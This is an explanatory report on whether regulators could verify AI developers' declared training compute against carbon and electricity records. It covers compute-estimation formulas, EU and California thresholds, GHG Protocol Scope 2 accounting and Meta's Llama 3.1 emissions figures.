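# Checking Declared AI Training Compute Against Carbon and Energy Accounts

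## Declared training compute and the proposal to check it against energy records

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Training a large language model can take more than 10^25 FLOP. In the European Union and California, some legal duties depend on this number, which developers calculate themselves.

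Outsiders have few ways to check a developer's declared training compute, but electricity records might offer one. Computer chips draw power, and many large companies already publish their electricity use and the associated greenhouse gas emissions. Carbon accounting converts metered electricity into tonnes of emissions. A regulator could in principle reverse this conversion to get from tonnes to kilowatt-hours, then estimate hours of chip time and the number of operations, and compare the result with the developer's declaration. Each step needs information that the emissions figure does not contain, so the usefulness of the check depends on how much accuracy is lost across the steps.

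### What developers must declare

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for regulating AI by training compute and sets out the idea of an energy check. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, argues that compute correlates with what a model can do, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that it tracks cost, so the burden falls on the richest companies. It also lists external verifiability as an advantage, because a third party such as a cloud company could potentially confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. The first three arguments hold up reasonably well whether or not anyone checks the figure, but much of the claim about verifiability is still untested.

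The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

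Two separate duties require a provider to put a compute figure in writing. The first is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what the notice should contain. Companies book their computing capacity well ahead, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The provider should give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it made the estimate, which need only be accurate to within 30%. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

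The second duty is documentation, which matters more for verification. A developer that puts its model's training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP has nothing to notify, but it must still keep technical documentation of the computing resources, training time and "known or estimated" energy consumption, and give it to the authorities on request. However, providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-source developer that understated its compute enough to fall below 10^25 FLOP could therefore avoid the documentation that might have exposed the understatement, at least until the Commission used its separate power to request information.

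These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the Commission body that uses the powers over general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers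 of models with systemic risk.

California set its threshold ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers of these models must publish a transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

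SB 53 does not require developers to state how much compute they used in training. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what a transparency report must contain, including a release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, plus summaries of risk assessments from the larger companies. A developer that publishes no such report is in effect declaring that its model stayed at or below 10^26, and a regulator in California has only that implied statement to test. The legislature seems to have seen this difficulty. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, and it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

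On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish included in that group some models that had advanced the frontier, and said that outsiders' guesses had generally been too high. AI companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors, and McCandlish accepted that publishing them has a downside. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, because a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models. Several of the best-known models therefore fall between the European and Californian thresholds, or perhaps below both, and the public evidence for where they fall is a statement by the company that trained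 them.

### Two ways to count

Nobody reads training compute off a dial. Developers and outside researchers estimate it, usually by one of two methods.

The hardware-based method starts from the accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium:

training compute = accelerators × peak FLOP/s × seconds of training × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the theoretical maximum on the manufacturer's data sheet, and it depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. The Nvidia H100, for years a standard chip for AI training, has a peak close to 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A chip's peak typically about doubles with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because some calculations cannot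 begin until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

The parameter-based method ignores the machines and counts the work that the model's design implies:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

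Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Only "active" parameters count, because some designs, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the model for any given token.

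Suppose a hypothetical developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, using 1,000 accelerators for 30 days. Each accelerator has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and utilisation is 40%. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the hardware method gives 1,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million × 0.4, or about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The parameter method gives 6 × 20 billion × 8 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within 10% of the hardware estimate.

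Different estimates of a real model's training compute can agree closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta documented in unusual detail, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple parameter formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. At 40% utilisation, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months the study gives as normal for a leading model.

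But Meta published the inputs. When someone has to assume one of them, the estimates can differ widely, and the Commission's guidelines contain what looks like an example. The Commission estimates that an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 hours on H100s and an assumed utilisation of 50%. To reach that total by the parameter formula, the model would have had to be trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the 36 trillion that is the highest figure for any other model on the Commission's list. If it was trained on 36 trillion, its utilisation was nearer 16%. The chip-hours may also have included work that the parameter formula leaves out. The model is far too small for this to matter legally, but the same discrepancy could arise with a large one.

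Epoch AI's error bands indicate how uncertain outside estimates of training compute generally are. Its best grade, "confident", means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate. Its lowest grade, "speculative", widens that to a factor of 31. Epoch grades its GPT-4 estimate, which relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, as speculative.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and does not force a company to reveal its model's design or the size of its dataset. Its weakness is that chip-hours are not broken down by job, so if two jobs share a chip, nobody can tell afterwards which operations belonged to which. They also stress that both methods yield approximations, and suggest that any rule should allow a margin of error.

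### The proposal for an energy check

Erben and colleagues worry that a provider might declare a model but understate its training compute, or might never declare the training run at all. The energy check addresses the first kind of evasion.

They propose that a regulator first ask for both standard estimates and compare them. If the two differ to an implausible degree, which they put at more than tenfold, or conflict with other information the provider has disclosed, they would treat that as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then demand to know how many chips were used, for how long, and how many parameters and tokens were involved. They also propose a third estimate, which the regulator would make itself by inferring the hours of hardware use from the energy consumed during training and converting those hours into operations. It would then check whether all three figures agree.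 They say the energy data could come from the AI Act's technical documentation or from companies' wider environmental reporting, but warn that data from either source would have to be "sufficiently granular".

The study's chapter on verification describes the energy check in two sentences, with no formula and no trial on a real model. The study is outside advice, and the Joint Research Centre states that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues call comparing estimates "highly feasible", which seems right legally, since the Commission can already ask for every input. The study is much more cautious about whether the comparison would be precise enough to show anything.

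Part of the reason for caution is ordinary error. According to earlier research cited in the study, the two standard estimates can differ by up to a factor of two even when nobody is cheating. A twofold gap is therefore weak evidence of misreporting. A tenfold gap would count as evidence, but a tolerance that wide could miss training runs well above the legal threshold. Suppose a run really took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the European threshold, and the provider declared 9.5 × 10^24, just under it. If the regulator allowed a tenfold gap between the declared and energy-based figures, the declaration would pass.

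The other, more basic limit, according to Erben and colleagues, is that comparing estimates would not detect fraud, because all the inputs come from the provider. A provider that wanted to halve its declared compute could halve the reported tokens, chip-hours and kilowatt-hours together, and the three estimates would still agree. The researchers think direct verification would require access to the hardware, either for the authority or for a third party it trusts. Comparing figures across providers could add some reliability, though not complete assurance.

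The third estimate, from energy, also shares inputs with the first, from hardware. Energy records can replace only two terms in the hardware formula, the number of accelerators and the time they ran. The obvious source for peak FLOP/s and utilisation is still the provider. If a company reported 20% utilisation when its chips had achieved 40%, the hardware and energy estimates would both be half the true value. Only the parameter estimate would differ from them, by a factor of two, which is within the normal range.

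The check is most useful when the energy figure comes from someone with no stake in the compute declaration, or from a record the company made for another purpose before the question of compute arose. Corporate environmental reports are attractive for this reason, but a typical report covers a whole company for a whole year, while a training run is one activity lasting a few months. The study also suggests other ways to verify a declaration, such as workload data from cloud companies, inference from a model's benchmark scores and protection for whistleblowers. An energy check would most likely be used alongside these.

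### The backward calculation

A regulator that has the training run's own energy consumption can start partway along the chain. One that has only a company's published carbon account must start from tonnes of greenhouse gas, and the whole calculation is then:

C = (G ÷ f) × s × 1 ÷ (PUE × v) × (3,600 × H × U ÷ p) × k

C is the training compute in FLOP. G is the company's reported emissions from electricity in kilograms, f is the emission factor, or the greenhouse gas attributed to one kilowatt-hour, and s is the share of the company's electricity that went into the training run. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, and v is a server's total electricity use divided by the electricity its accelerators use. H is the peak FLOP/s of one accelerator, U is the utilisation, p is the average power one accelerator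 draws in kilowatts, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The factor k is the ratio of the operations the law counts to the operations the run performed.

Epoch AI already uses the middle of this chain in the opposite direction, to estimate the power draw of training runs. It multiplies the number of accelerators by the power of each, then by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by a PUE of 1.08 for 2025. The 1.82 comes from an Nvidia server rated at 10.2 kilowatts that holds eight 700-watt H100s.

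Suppose the invented developer from earlier reports 4,000 tonnes of company-wide emissions from electricity, at 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which implies 10 million kilowatt-hours. A tenth of that, 1 million kilowatt-hours, went into the training run. Dividing by 1.08 and by 1.82 leaves about 509,000 kilowatt-hours for the accelerators. At 0.7 kilowatts each, they ran for roughly 727,000 accelerator-hours, close to the true 720,000 (1,000 accelerators for 30 days). With a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, 40% utilisation and k set to 1, the result is 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the earlier estimates because every input was chosen to be correct. The factors multiply, so an error in any of them carries through in full to the result. If the run's share of the electricity was actually a fifth, for example, the true compute was twice as high.

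The calculation needs one premise for each link:

1. Emissions to electricity: the regulator knows which emission factor the company applied, and the reported tonnes still reflect the electricity it consumed.
2. Company to training run: the company's account includes the sites where the training took place, and someone can separate the run's electricity from everything else the company did that year.
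3. Building to processor: the regulator knows how much of the electricity went to cooling, power conversion and the other parts of the servers, at those sites and in those months.
4. Processor to operations: the regulator knows the type of accelerator, the power it actually drew, the numerical precision and the utilisation, and has at least some of this from a source other than the declaration it is testing.
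5. Operations to the legal total: the metered run contains the operations that the law counts and no others, or the regulator can correct for the difference.

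## How carbon accounting converts electricity into emissions, and what is lost in reverse

The backward calculation first converts a company's reported tonnes of greenhouse gas into kilowatt-hours of electricity. The accuracy lost in this step depends on how the company calculated the tonnes. Most large companies that report emissions follow the same rules, so at least the method is well known.

The rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a partnership between the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of companies. Its Corporate Standard (2004) covers a company's emissions as a whole, and its Scope 2 Guidance (2015) covers the electricity a company buys. Companies originally followed these documents by choice, but several mandatory disclosure regimes now build on them.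 One is IFRS S2, an international standard for disclosing climate risks to investors. Because IFRS S2 refers to the GHG Protocol, the UK government commissioned an advisory committee to respond to the latest proposed changes to the Protocol, according to the Financial Reporting Council, the committee's secretariat.

### From metered electricity to tonnes

A company first sets its organisational boundary, which determines the sites and activities its emissions account covers. It then sorts its emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 comes from fuel the company burns itself, for example in its gas turbines. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that the company buys and uses. Scope 3 comes from its suppliers and customers, and usually includes the cloud computing it rents. A regulator estimating the company's electricity use would normally start with Scope 2, after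 taking out any purchased heat or cooling.

The next step is to collect activity data, a measure of whatever causes the emissions. For electricity, this is the number of kilowatt-hours on the company's meters or supplier bills. The company multiplies it by an emission factor, usually given in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. This unit counts other greenhouse gases according to how strongly they warm the climate. For electricity from one grid, the sum is:

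emissions in tonnes = kilowatt-hours × emission factor ÷ 1,000

A company with sites on several grids does this for each one and adds up the results.

Choosing the emission factor is harder than the arithmetic because many power plants feed a grid at once, and nobody can trace electricity from a particular plant to a particular building. The Scope 2 Guidance therefore has companies calculate emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where the company operates. The market-based method, which companies must add where they have information about their supply contracts, uses the emissions of the generators they contract with. GHG Protocol's summary of the Guidance explains that a company can buy low-carbon power from its supplier or directly from a generator, or buy certificates separately from the electricity. A certificate records that a generator,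 such as a wind farm, produced a certain amount of electricity, and the company that uses the certificate can apply that generator's emission factor to its own consumption.

For electricity that no contract covers, the company is supposed to use the residual mix, which is the average emissions of power that nobody else has claimed. If no residual mix is available, it can currently use the grid average instead.

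The market-based rules only loosely restrict when and where the matching electricity is generated. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* gives the example of a company that matches electricity used at night by a building in California with certificates from a generator in Texas that ran during the day. The market-based figure is best understood as a record of what the company bought, and may bear little relation to the power plants that were running when the company used electricity.

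The main alternative to the GHG Protocol is ISO 14064-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It also produces an emissions account for a whole organisation, mostly by multiplying activity data by emission factors, but it uses six categories instead of three scopes and puts purchased energy in the second category. A regulator working backward from an ISO account would face much the same difficulties. The distinction should soon disappear, because GHG Protocol (2026) announced on 29 July that it and ISO would combine their corporate standards into one.

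### The same sum in reverse

The hypothetical developer from the earlier calculation used 10 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in a year, or 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and reported 4,000 tonnes of emissions. If the regulator knows that the factor was 0.40 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, it can recover the 10 GWh exactly. If it knows only that the factor was between 0.35 and 0.45, its estimate could be anywhere from 8.9 GWh (11% too low) to 11.4 GWh (14% too high). Those errors are smaller than the 30% that the European Commission allows in declarations, but converting emissions to electricity is only the first step in checking declared compute.

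A range that narrow is plausible when all the company's sites are on one grid and it used a recent location-based factor. Even then, the regulator may have to guess which factor the company chose. Under the current Guidance, a location-based factor can be an average for a local area, a region or a whole country. It can also be out of date, because grid statistics often appear after a company has to report. If the company names its source, as many do, the regulator can resolve most of this uncertainty.

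Adding emissions from several grids into one total loses much more information. Suppose the developer has one site on a mostly coal-fired grid, at 0.70 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and another on a grid with plenty of hydropower, at 0.05. The 4,000 tonnes could come from 5.7 GWh used at the coal-heavy site, 80 GWh used at the hydropower site, or any mixture in between. Even if the regulator knew both factors perfectly, it could not work out the total electricity used unless it also knew how the electricity or the emissions divided between the two sites.

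This matters for AI training because companies have some choice over where to do it. An extra 10 GWh would add only 500 tonnes to the account at the hydropower site, but 7,000 at the other site. A very large training run could therefore add little to the emissions of a company that trains on a clean grid.

The market-based method can completely hide how much electricity a developer used. If the developer buys wind certificates for all 10 GWh, its market-based emissions are zero, as they would be if it used 1 GWh or 1,000 GWh and bought enough certificates. A regulator cannot recover the electricity use by dividing emissions by the emission factor, because both are zero. Partial coverage can make the use look smaller than it was. If the developer has certificates for 9 of its 10 GWh, and the rest has a factor of 0.40 tonnes per MWh, it would report 400 tonnes, and a regulator unaware of the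 certificates would conclude that it had used 1 GWh.

A regulator should therefore use the location-based figure, which is often available. According to GHG Protocol, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards require both location-based and market-based figures, while the IFRS standards require only the location-based one.

### What else an annual total leaves out

An annual total does not show when a developer used the electricity. The invented developer's run used 1 GWh in 30 days. If its other 9 GWh were spread evenly over the year, the developer drew about 2,420 kilowatts during the run and about 1,030 kilowatts the rest of the time. An hourly record would show that rise clearly. The annual total would be the same if the developer had never trained the model and had used the extra 1 GWh for something else, spread over the year.

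A run can also span two reporting years. If this one began on 17 December and ended on 15 January, half its electricity would fall in each year's account. A regulator would need both reports, and the second might not appear until more than a year after the run ended.

Some of the kilowatt-hours may be estimates. A company without its own meter in a shared building might estimate its consumption from its floor area or from a similar site. This is common enough that GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* has an entry on calculating Scope 2 emissions without activity data. The problem is probably minor for a large data centre, whose operator has a big electricity bill and so good reason to check the meter, but it could be more serious for a company that rents part of one.

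Past figures can also change. Companies must choose a base year with verifiable data for tracking later emissions, and explain their choice (Exponential Roadmap Initiative, *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard*, 2025). They have to adjust that year's emissions if the company's structure or methods change, according to Altiorem's summary of the standard, *The greenhouse gas protocol*.

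These adjustments make trends easier to compare, but they can mislead someone trying to work out how much electricity was used in a particular year. If the developer bought a smaller company that had used 2 GWh in the base year, with the same emission factor, the developer's base-year emissions would be restated from 4,000 to 4,800 tonnes. A regulator that started from the new figure would calculate 12 GWh for a year in which the developer itself had used 10. Keeping the original report solves this if the regulator knows there are two versions. The rules on base years and data quality may also change, since the GHG Protocol has a working group reviewing both (GHG Protocol, 2025).

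### When a company publishes its electricity use

Many large companies publish their electricity use in megawatt-hours alongside their emissions. A regulator can then use the electricity figure directly instead of estimating it from emissions. It doesn't need an emission factor, and it doesn't matter how many certificates the company bought or how many grids it used.

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, found that technology companies based in East Asia and the Pacific used the most electricity and sourced only 18.5% of it from renewables, compared with 68% for those in North America (Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*). Those percentages show how misleading it would be to infer electricity use from market-based emissions. If a company with each region's share of renewables used 10 GWh, and emissions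 were counted as zero for the renewable part and 0.40 tonnes per MWh for the rest, the East Asia and Pacific company would report 3,260 tonnes and the North American one 1,280. A regulator working backward from those totals without knowing about the renewables would think the first company had used about two and a half times as much electricity as the second.

Reported emissions can still help check published electricity figures. Dividing location-based emissions by kilowatt-hours gives the average factor the company must have used, which should be close to the published factors for the grids where it operates. If the invented developer reported 4,000 tonnes but only 5 GWh, the implied factor would be 0.80 kg per kWh, and a regulator could reasonably ask why it was so far above the local average. This check would catch a company that understated its electricity without lowering its emissions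 figure, but not one that reduced both by the same proportion.

Even when a company publishes megawatt-hours, the figure is usually still an annual total for the whole company and can contain estimates.

### Accounting for one piece of software

Another standard, Software Carbon Intensity, avoids the company-wide total by starting from a piece of software. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, developed it, and it became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in 2024. Its formula is:

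SCI = (E × I + M) per R

E is the electricity the software uses, in kilowatt-hours, and I is the emission factor of the local grid. M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware. R is the unit the developer wants to measure against, such as one user or one request. Buying certificates or carbon offsets does not lower the score.

If a developer chose one complete training run as R, the score would be close to what a regulator wants. The hypothetical developer's run used 1 million kilowatt-hours, which at 0.40 kilograms each produces 400 tonnes. Adding 50 tonnes for the hardware gives a score of 450 tonnes per training run. To work backward, the regulator would subtract the 50 tonnes and divide by 0.40. If it knew only that the hardware's share was between zero and 100 tonnes, it would get between 0.88 and 1.13 million kilowatt-hours. That range is about as wide as the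 one from the uncertain emission factor, but it applies to the run alone, so the regulator would not also have to divide the company's electricity between its activities.

The main drawback is that the developer makes most of the choices. It decides which computers count as part of the software, and it can estimate electricity use with a model if it has no meter. It can also choose a different R, such as a thousand chatbot answers, but the resulting score would be useless for checking training compute, even if calculated perfectly. Companies don't have to publish a score, so a regulator that wanted one for each training run would probably have to require it and specify the unit.

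### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025) proposed revising the rules for converting electricity into emissions and invited comments from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026. The revision would keep both methods but tighten each.

For the location-based method, companies would choose emission factors from a ranked list. They would start with the smallest grid area with an available factor, then look for the shortest time interval. They would also prefer factors that account for electricity imported from other grids. They would have to use the most precise factor that is free, public, from a credible source and able to be matched to their own consumption data. A company with only annual consumption data could therefore continue to use an annual factor.

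On balance this would make the backward calculation easier, because a regulator could look up the same free factors and narrow down which one the company had used. But companies may still buy more detailed factors, and companies on the same grid may have consumption data of different quality, as respondents to the consultation pointed out.

Hourly factors would also add a source of error when a regulator converts emissions back into electricity. Suppose a grid's factor is 0.20 for half the hours in a year and 0.60 for the other half. A developer that used 10 GWh evenly would report 4,000 tonnes, but one that used 60% of it in the cleaner hours would report 3,600. A regulator that divided by the simple average of 0.40 would estimate the second developer's consumption at 9 GWh, 10% too low. The error should usually be smaller for AI training, which tends to run day and night.

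The market-based method would change more. Companies above a certain size would have to match each certificate to electricity they used in the same hour. The generator would also have to be on the company's grid or able to deliver power to it. A second GHG Protocol post, also called *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, gives the example of a retailer that uses electricity around the clock. Today it could buy only solar certificates and claim to run entirely on renewables, including at night. Under the proposal, those certificates would cover only the hours when solar panels were producing or when stored solar power reached the grid.

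Fewer companies would then be able to report market-based emissions of zero. If the invented developer had solar certificates for 30% of its consumption, matched by the hour, and a residual-mix factor of 0.45, it would report 3,150 tonnes for the other 7 GWh. A regulator could use that figure to estimate the uncovered electricity. But another part of the proposal would make the factor harder to guess. Where no residual mix is available, companies would have to use a factor for fossil-fuel power instead of the grid average. If that factor were 0.80 and the regulator assumed 0.40, its estimate of the uncovered electricity would be double the true amount.

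Seventy per cent of respondents to the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 consultation gave hourly matching little or no support (Todea, *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, 2026). Only 22% strongly favoured it, and among businesses 12% did (Trellis, *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*). The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). Opponents worried that hourly matching would discourage companies from buying clean energy and create too much administrative and auditing work. Many also thought it should be optional. Responses to the location-based changes were mixed.

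GHG Protocol had said it would not simply count consultation comments, but its standards board changed direction in July 2026 and asked the technical working group to develop several approaches to market-based reporting, reflecting different views of how buying clean electricity reduces emissions. The group was due to meet in September. A new public consultation will follow in the second quarter of 2027, and the joint standard with ISO should appear in the fourth quarter of 2028, according to GHG Protocol (2026). The original plan was to publish the revised Scope 2 rules in late 2027 and phase them in over several years. Even if the final standard includes hourly matching, companies are therefore unlikely to have to follow it before 2029.

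The joint standard may also help a regulator, because GHG Protocol is considering separate statements for a company's physical emissions, its market-based emissions and the effects of its climate projects. It already advises companies that want to start early not to subtract one of these from another. A separate physical statement should make it harder to confuse emissions from electricity use with the effect of certificates.

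### Whether outsiders would see hourly consumption

The proposed hourly matching rule governs how companies calculate their emissions, and it applies only to electricity they want to cover with certificates or other contracts. It does not require them to publish their hourly consumption, so it would not let outsiders see when a company's electricity use rose and fell, which might indicate when it was training a model.

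WattTime (2025), a non-profit that works on measuring emissions from electricity, describes the likely result as an annual score, the percentage of a company's electricity that it matched, hour by hour, with clean generation in the same region. Such a score would help a regulator find the annual total. The developer with solar certificates would score 30%, so the 7 GWh the regulator had inferred from the emissions would be 70% of the total, and the total would be 10 GWh. But the regulator could not tell from the score when the electricity was used. A company that matched 70% of its consumption in every hour would score 70% whether its electricity use was flat all year or doubled for a month.

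Companies without hourly data could use a typical pattern for similar customers or, as a last resort, divide their annual consumption by the 8,760 hours in a year. For the invented developer, this flat average would be about 1,140 kilowatts for every hour, including the month when it drew 2,420, so the data wouldn't show the training run. But the proposal requires companies to use the most precise data they have, so an operator with hourly meters couldn't choose the flat average to hide something.

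Smaller consumers could avoid hourly matching. GHG Protocol asked respondents to choose an exemption threshold of 5, 10 or 50 GWh a year in each market region. Training Llama 3.1 405B on Meta's 16,384 chips for 67 days would have used about 36 GWh, if the chips ran at their rated power and Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling were right. On the same assumptions, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, would need about 9.5 GWh. A developer that used little other electricity in the region could train such a model and remain exempt under a 10 GWh threshold. The largest AI companies probably use far more than that in most places where they train.

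The certificates could reveal more than the score. Under the proposal, a company could use each certificate only for electricity it consumed in the hour the certificate covers. If a certificate registry published the company's name, the hour and the amount, outsiders would know that the company had consumed at least that much electricity in that hour. If the company covered all its consumption with certificates, they would show its full hourly load. The invented developer would need certificates for about 1.4 more megawatt-hours in every hour of its training run. However, the proposed rules require certificates to disclose where the generator is, but not where the buyer consumes the electricity. The hourly record would also cover everything the company did in that region, so it might show a rise in electricity use without showing that a training run had caused it.

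Some companies are moving towards hourly accounting anyway. Google tracks clean energy by the hour with what it calls granular certificates, and is expanding their use (Stauffer (2026), in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis. But it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). A company could meet such a requirement by publishing only a percentage, not the hourly consumption behind it.

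The data would be more useful to a regulator that can demand a company's records, as the European Commission can. A company that matches its certificates by the hour has to keep hourly consumption figures for its emissions account, whether or not anyone later asks about a model. Large data centres probably have hourly meter readings already, so the main gain would be a consistent record that the regulator could compare with the dates of a declared training run.

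## Which energy figures are independent of the declared compute

An energy figure can test a declaration of training compute only if the two come from separate sources. If a developer calculates both its kilowatt-hours and its compute from the same accelerator-hours, the two results will agree even if the hours are wrong. This is easy to miss, because a published figure looks the same whether somebody measured it or calculated it. Many of the energy and carbon figures available for individual AI models are calculated. Records based on meter readings also exist, and governments are creating more of them, but they cover whole buildings or companies, and outsiders often see only totals.

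### Meters, sensors and calculations

Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, sort methods of determining AI's electricity use into physical measurement, readings from sensors inside the hardware, and estimates from specifications. They study carbon footprints, for which a rough estimate is often good enough, but the differences between these methods matter more for verification.

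A physical meter measures the electricity that flows through it, so its reading rises with more chips or busier chips, whatever compute the developer later declares. Operators can put a meter on a building's main supply, on the power distribution unit that feeds a rack of servers, or inside a server. Kim and colleagues point out that a meter closer to the main supply gives a more accurate total but makes it harder to tell which equipment used the electricity. The building's main meter is probably the hardest to tamper with, because the electricity supplier bills from it, but it is the least informative about any one training run.

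Chip telemetry is more specific because it can isolate a single training run. Nvidia's GPUs have built-in power sensors that programs such as nvidia-smi can read, and Intel's processors estimate their own power use and that of their memory. A developer that saves these readings for the chips and dates of a run has an energy figure for it, although the figure leaves out cooling and may miss other loads. The figure doesn't depend on a count of operations, so it could reveal an honest mistake in the declared compute. It is much less useful against a dishonest developer, who collects the readings with its own software and could hand over the logs for only half the chips.

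A calculated figure involves no measurement of electricity at all. The usual formula is:

energy = accelerator-hours × rated power × allowances for servers and cooling

The hardware-based formula for compute, written in the same units, is:

training compute = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

When a developer calculates both energy and compute from the same accelerator-hours, dividing one figure by the other cancels the hours and leaves only properties of the chips and the building. The ratio is the same for 10,000 accelerator-hours as for 10 million. Comparing the two figures can therefore show a regulator whether the developer did its arithmetic correctly and used sensible values for power and utilisation, but not how long the chips ran.

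A regulator can test a declaration against a meter reading, or against telemetry if it has some reason to trust the logs, but not against a figure calculated from accelerator-hours. It therefore needs to know how the developer got an energy figure before using it.

### Meta's carbon figures for Llama 3.1

Meta published unusually full figures for its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. Its model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives the accelerator-hours (which Meta calls GPU hours) and estimated emissions for each of the three model sizes. The chips were Nvidia H100s rated at 700 watts. The last column below divides the emissions by the hours.

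| Model | Accelerator-hours (millions) | Location-based emissions (tonnes) | Kilograms per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 420 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 | 2,040 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 | 8,930 | 0.290 |
| Total | 39.3 | 11,390 | 0.290 |

Meta's totals are consistent with each other. At 700 watts, 39.3 million accelerator-hours come to 27.5 GWh, so 11,390 tonnes of emissions implies 0.414 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. That rate may include an allowance for cooling. Meta describes the power figure as adjusted for data-centre efficiency, but the 700 watts in the card is the chip's unadjusted rated power. If Meta applied a PUE of 1.08 separately, the underlying emission factor was about 0.38.

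Reversing the calculation returns the number of accelerator-hours Meta started with. Dividing 11,390 tonnes by 0.414 kilograms per kilowatt-hour gives 27.5 million kilowatt-hours, and dividing that by 0.7 kilowatts gives 39.3 million accelerator-hours.

That result was bound to come out right because the 0.414 came from the same total, but the factor also works for each model separately. It gives 1.45 million accelerator-hours for the smallest model, 7.04 million for the middle one and 30.8 million for the largest. These are all within 1% of what Meta reported, and rounding explains the difference. Metered electricity would probably give a somewhat different ratio for each training run, because cooling needs change with the weather and chips draw less power when they are waiting for data. The steady ratio is good evidence that Meta multiplied the hours by a constant, which is also the method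 the card describes.

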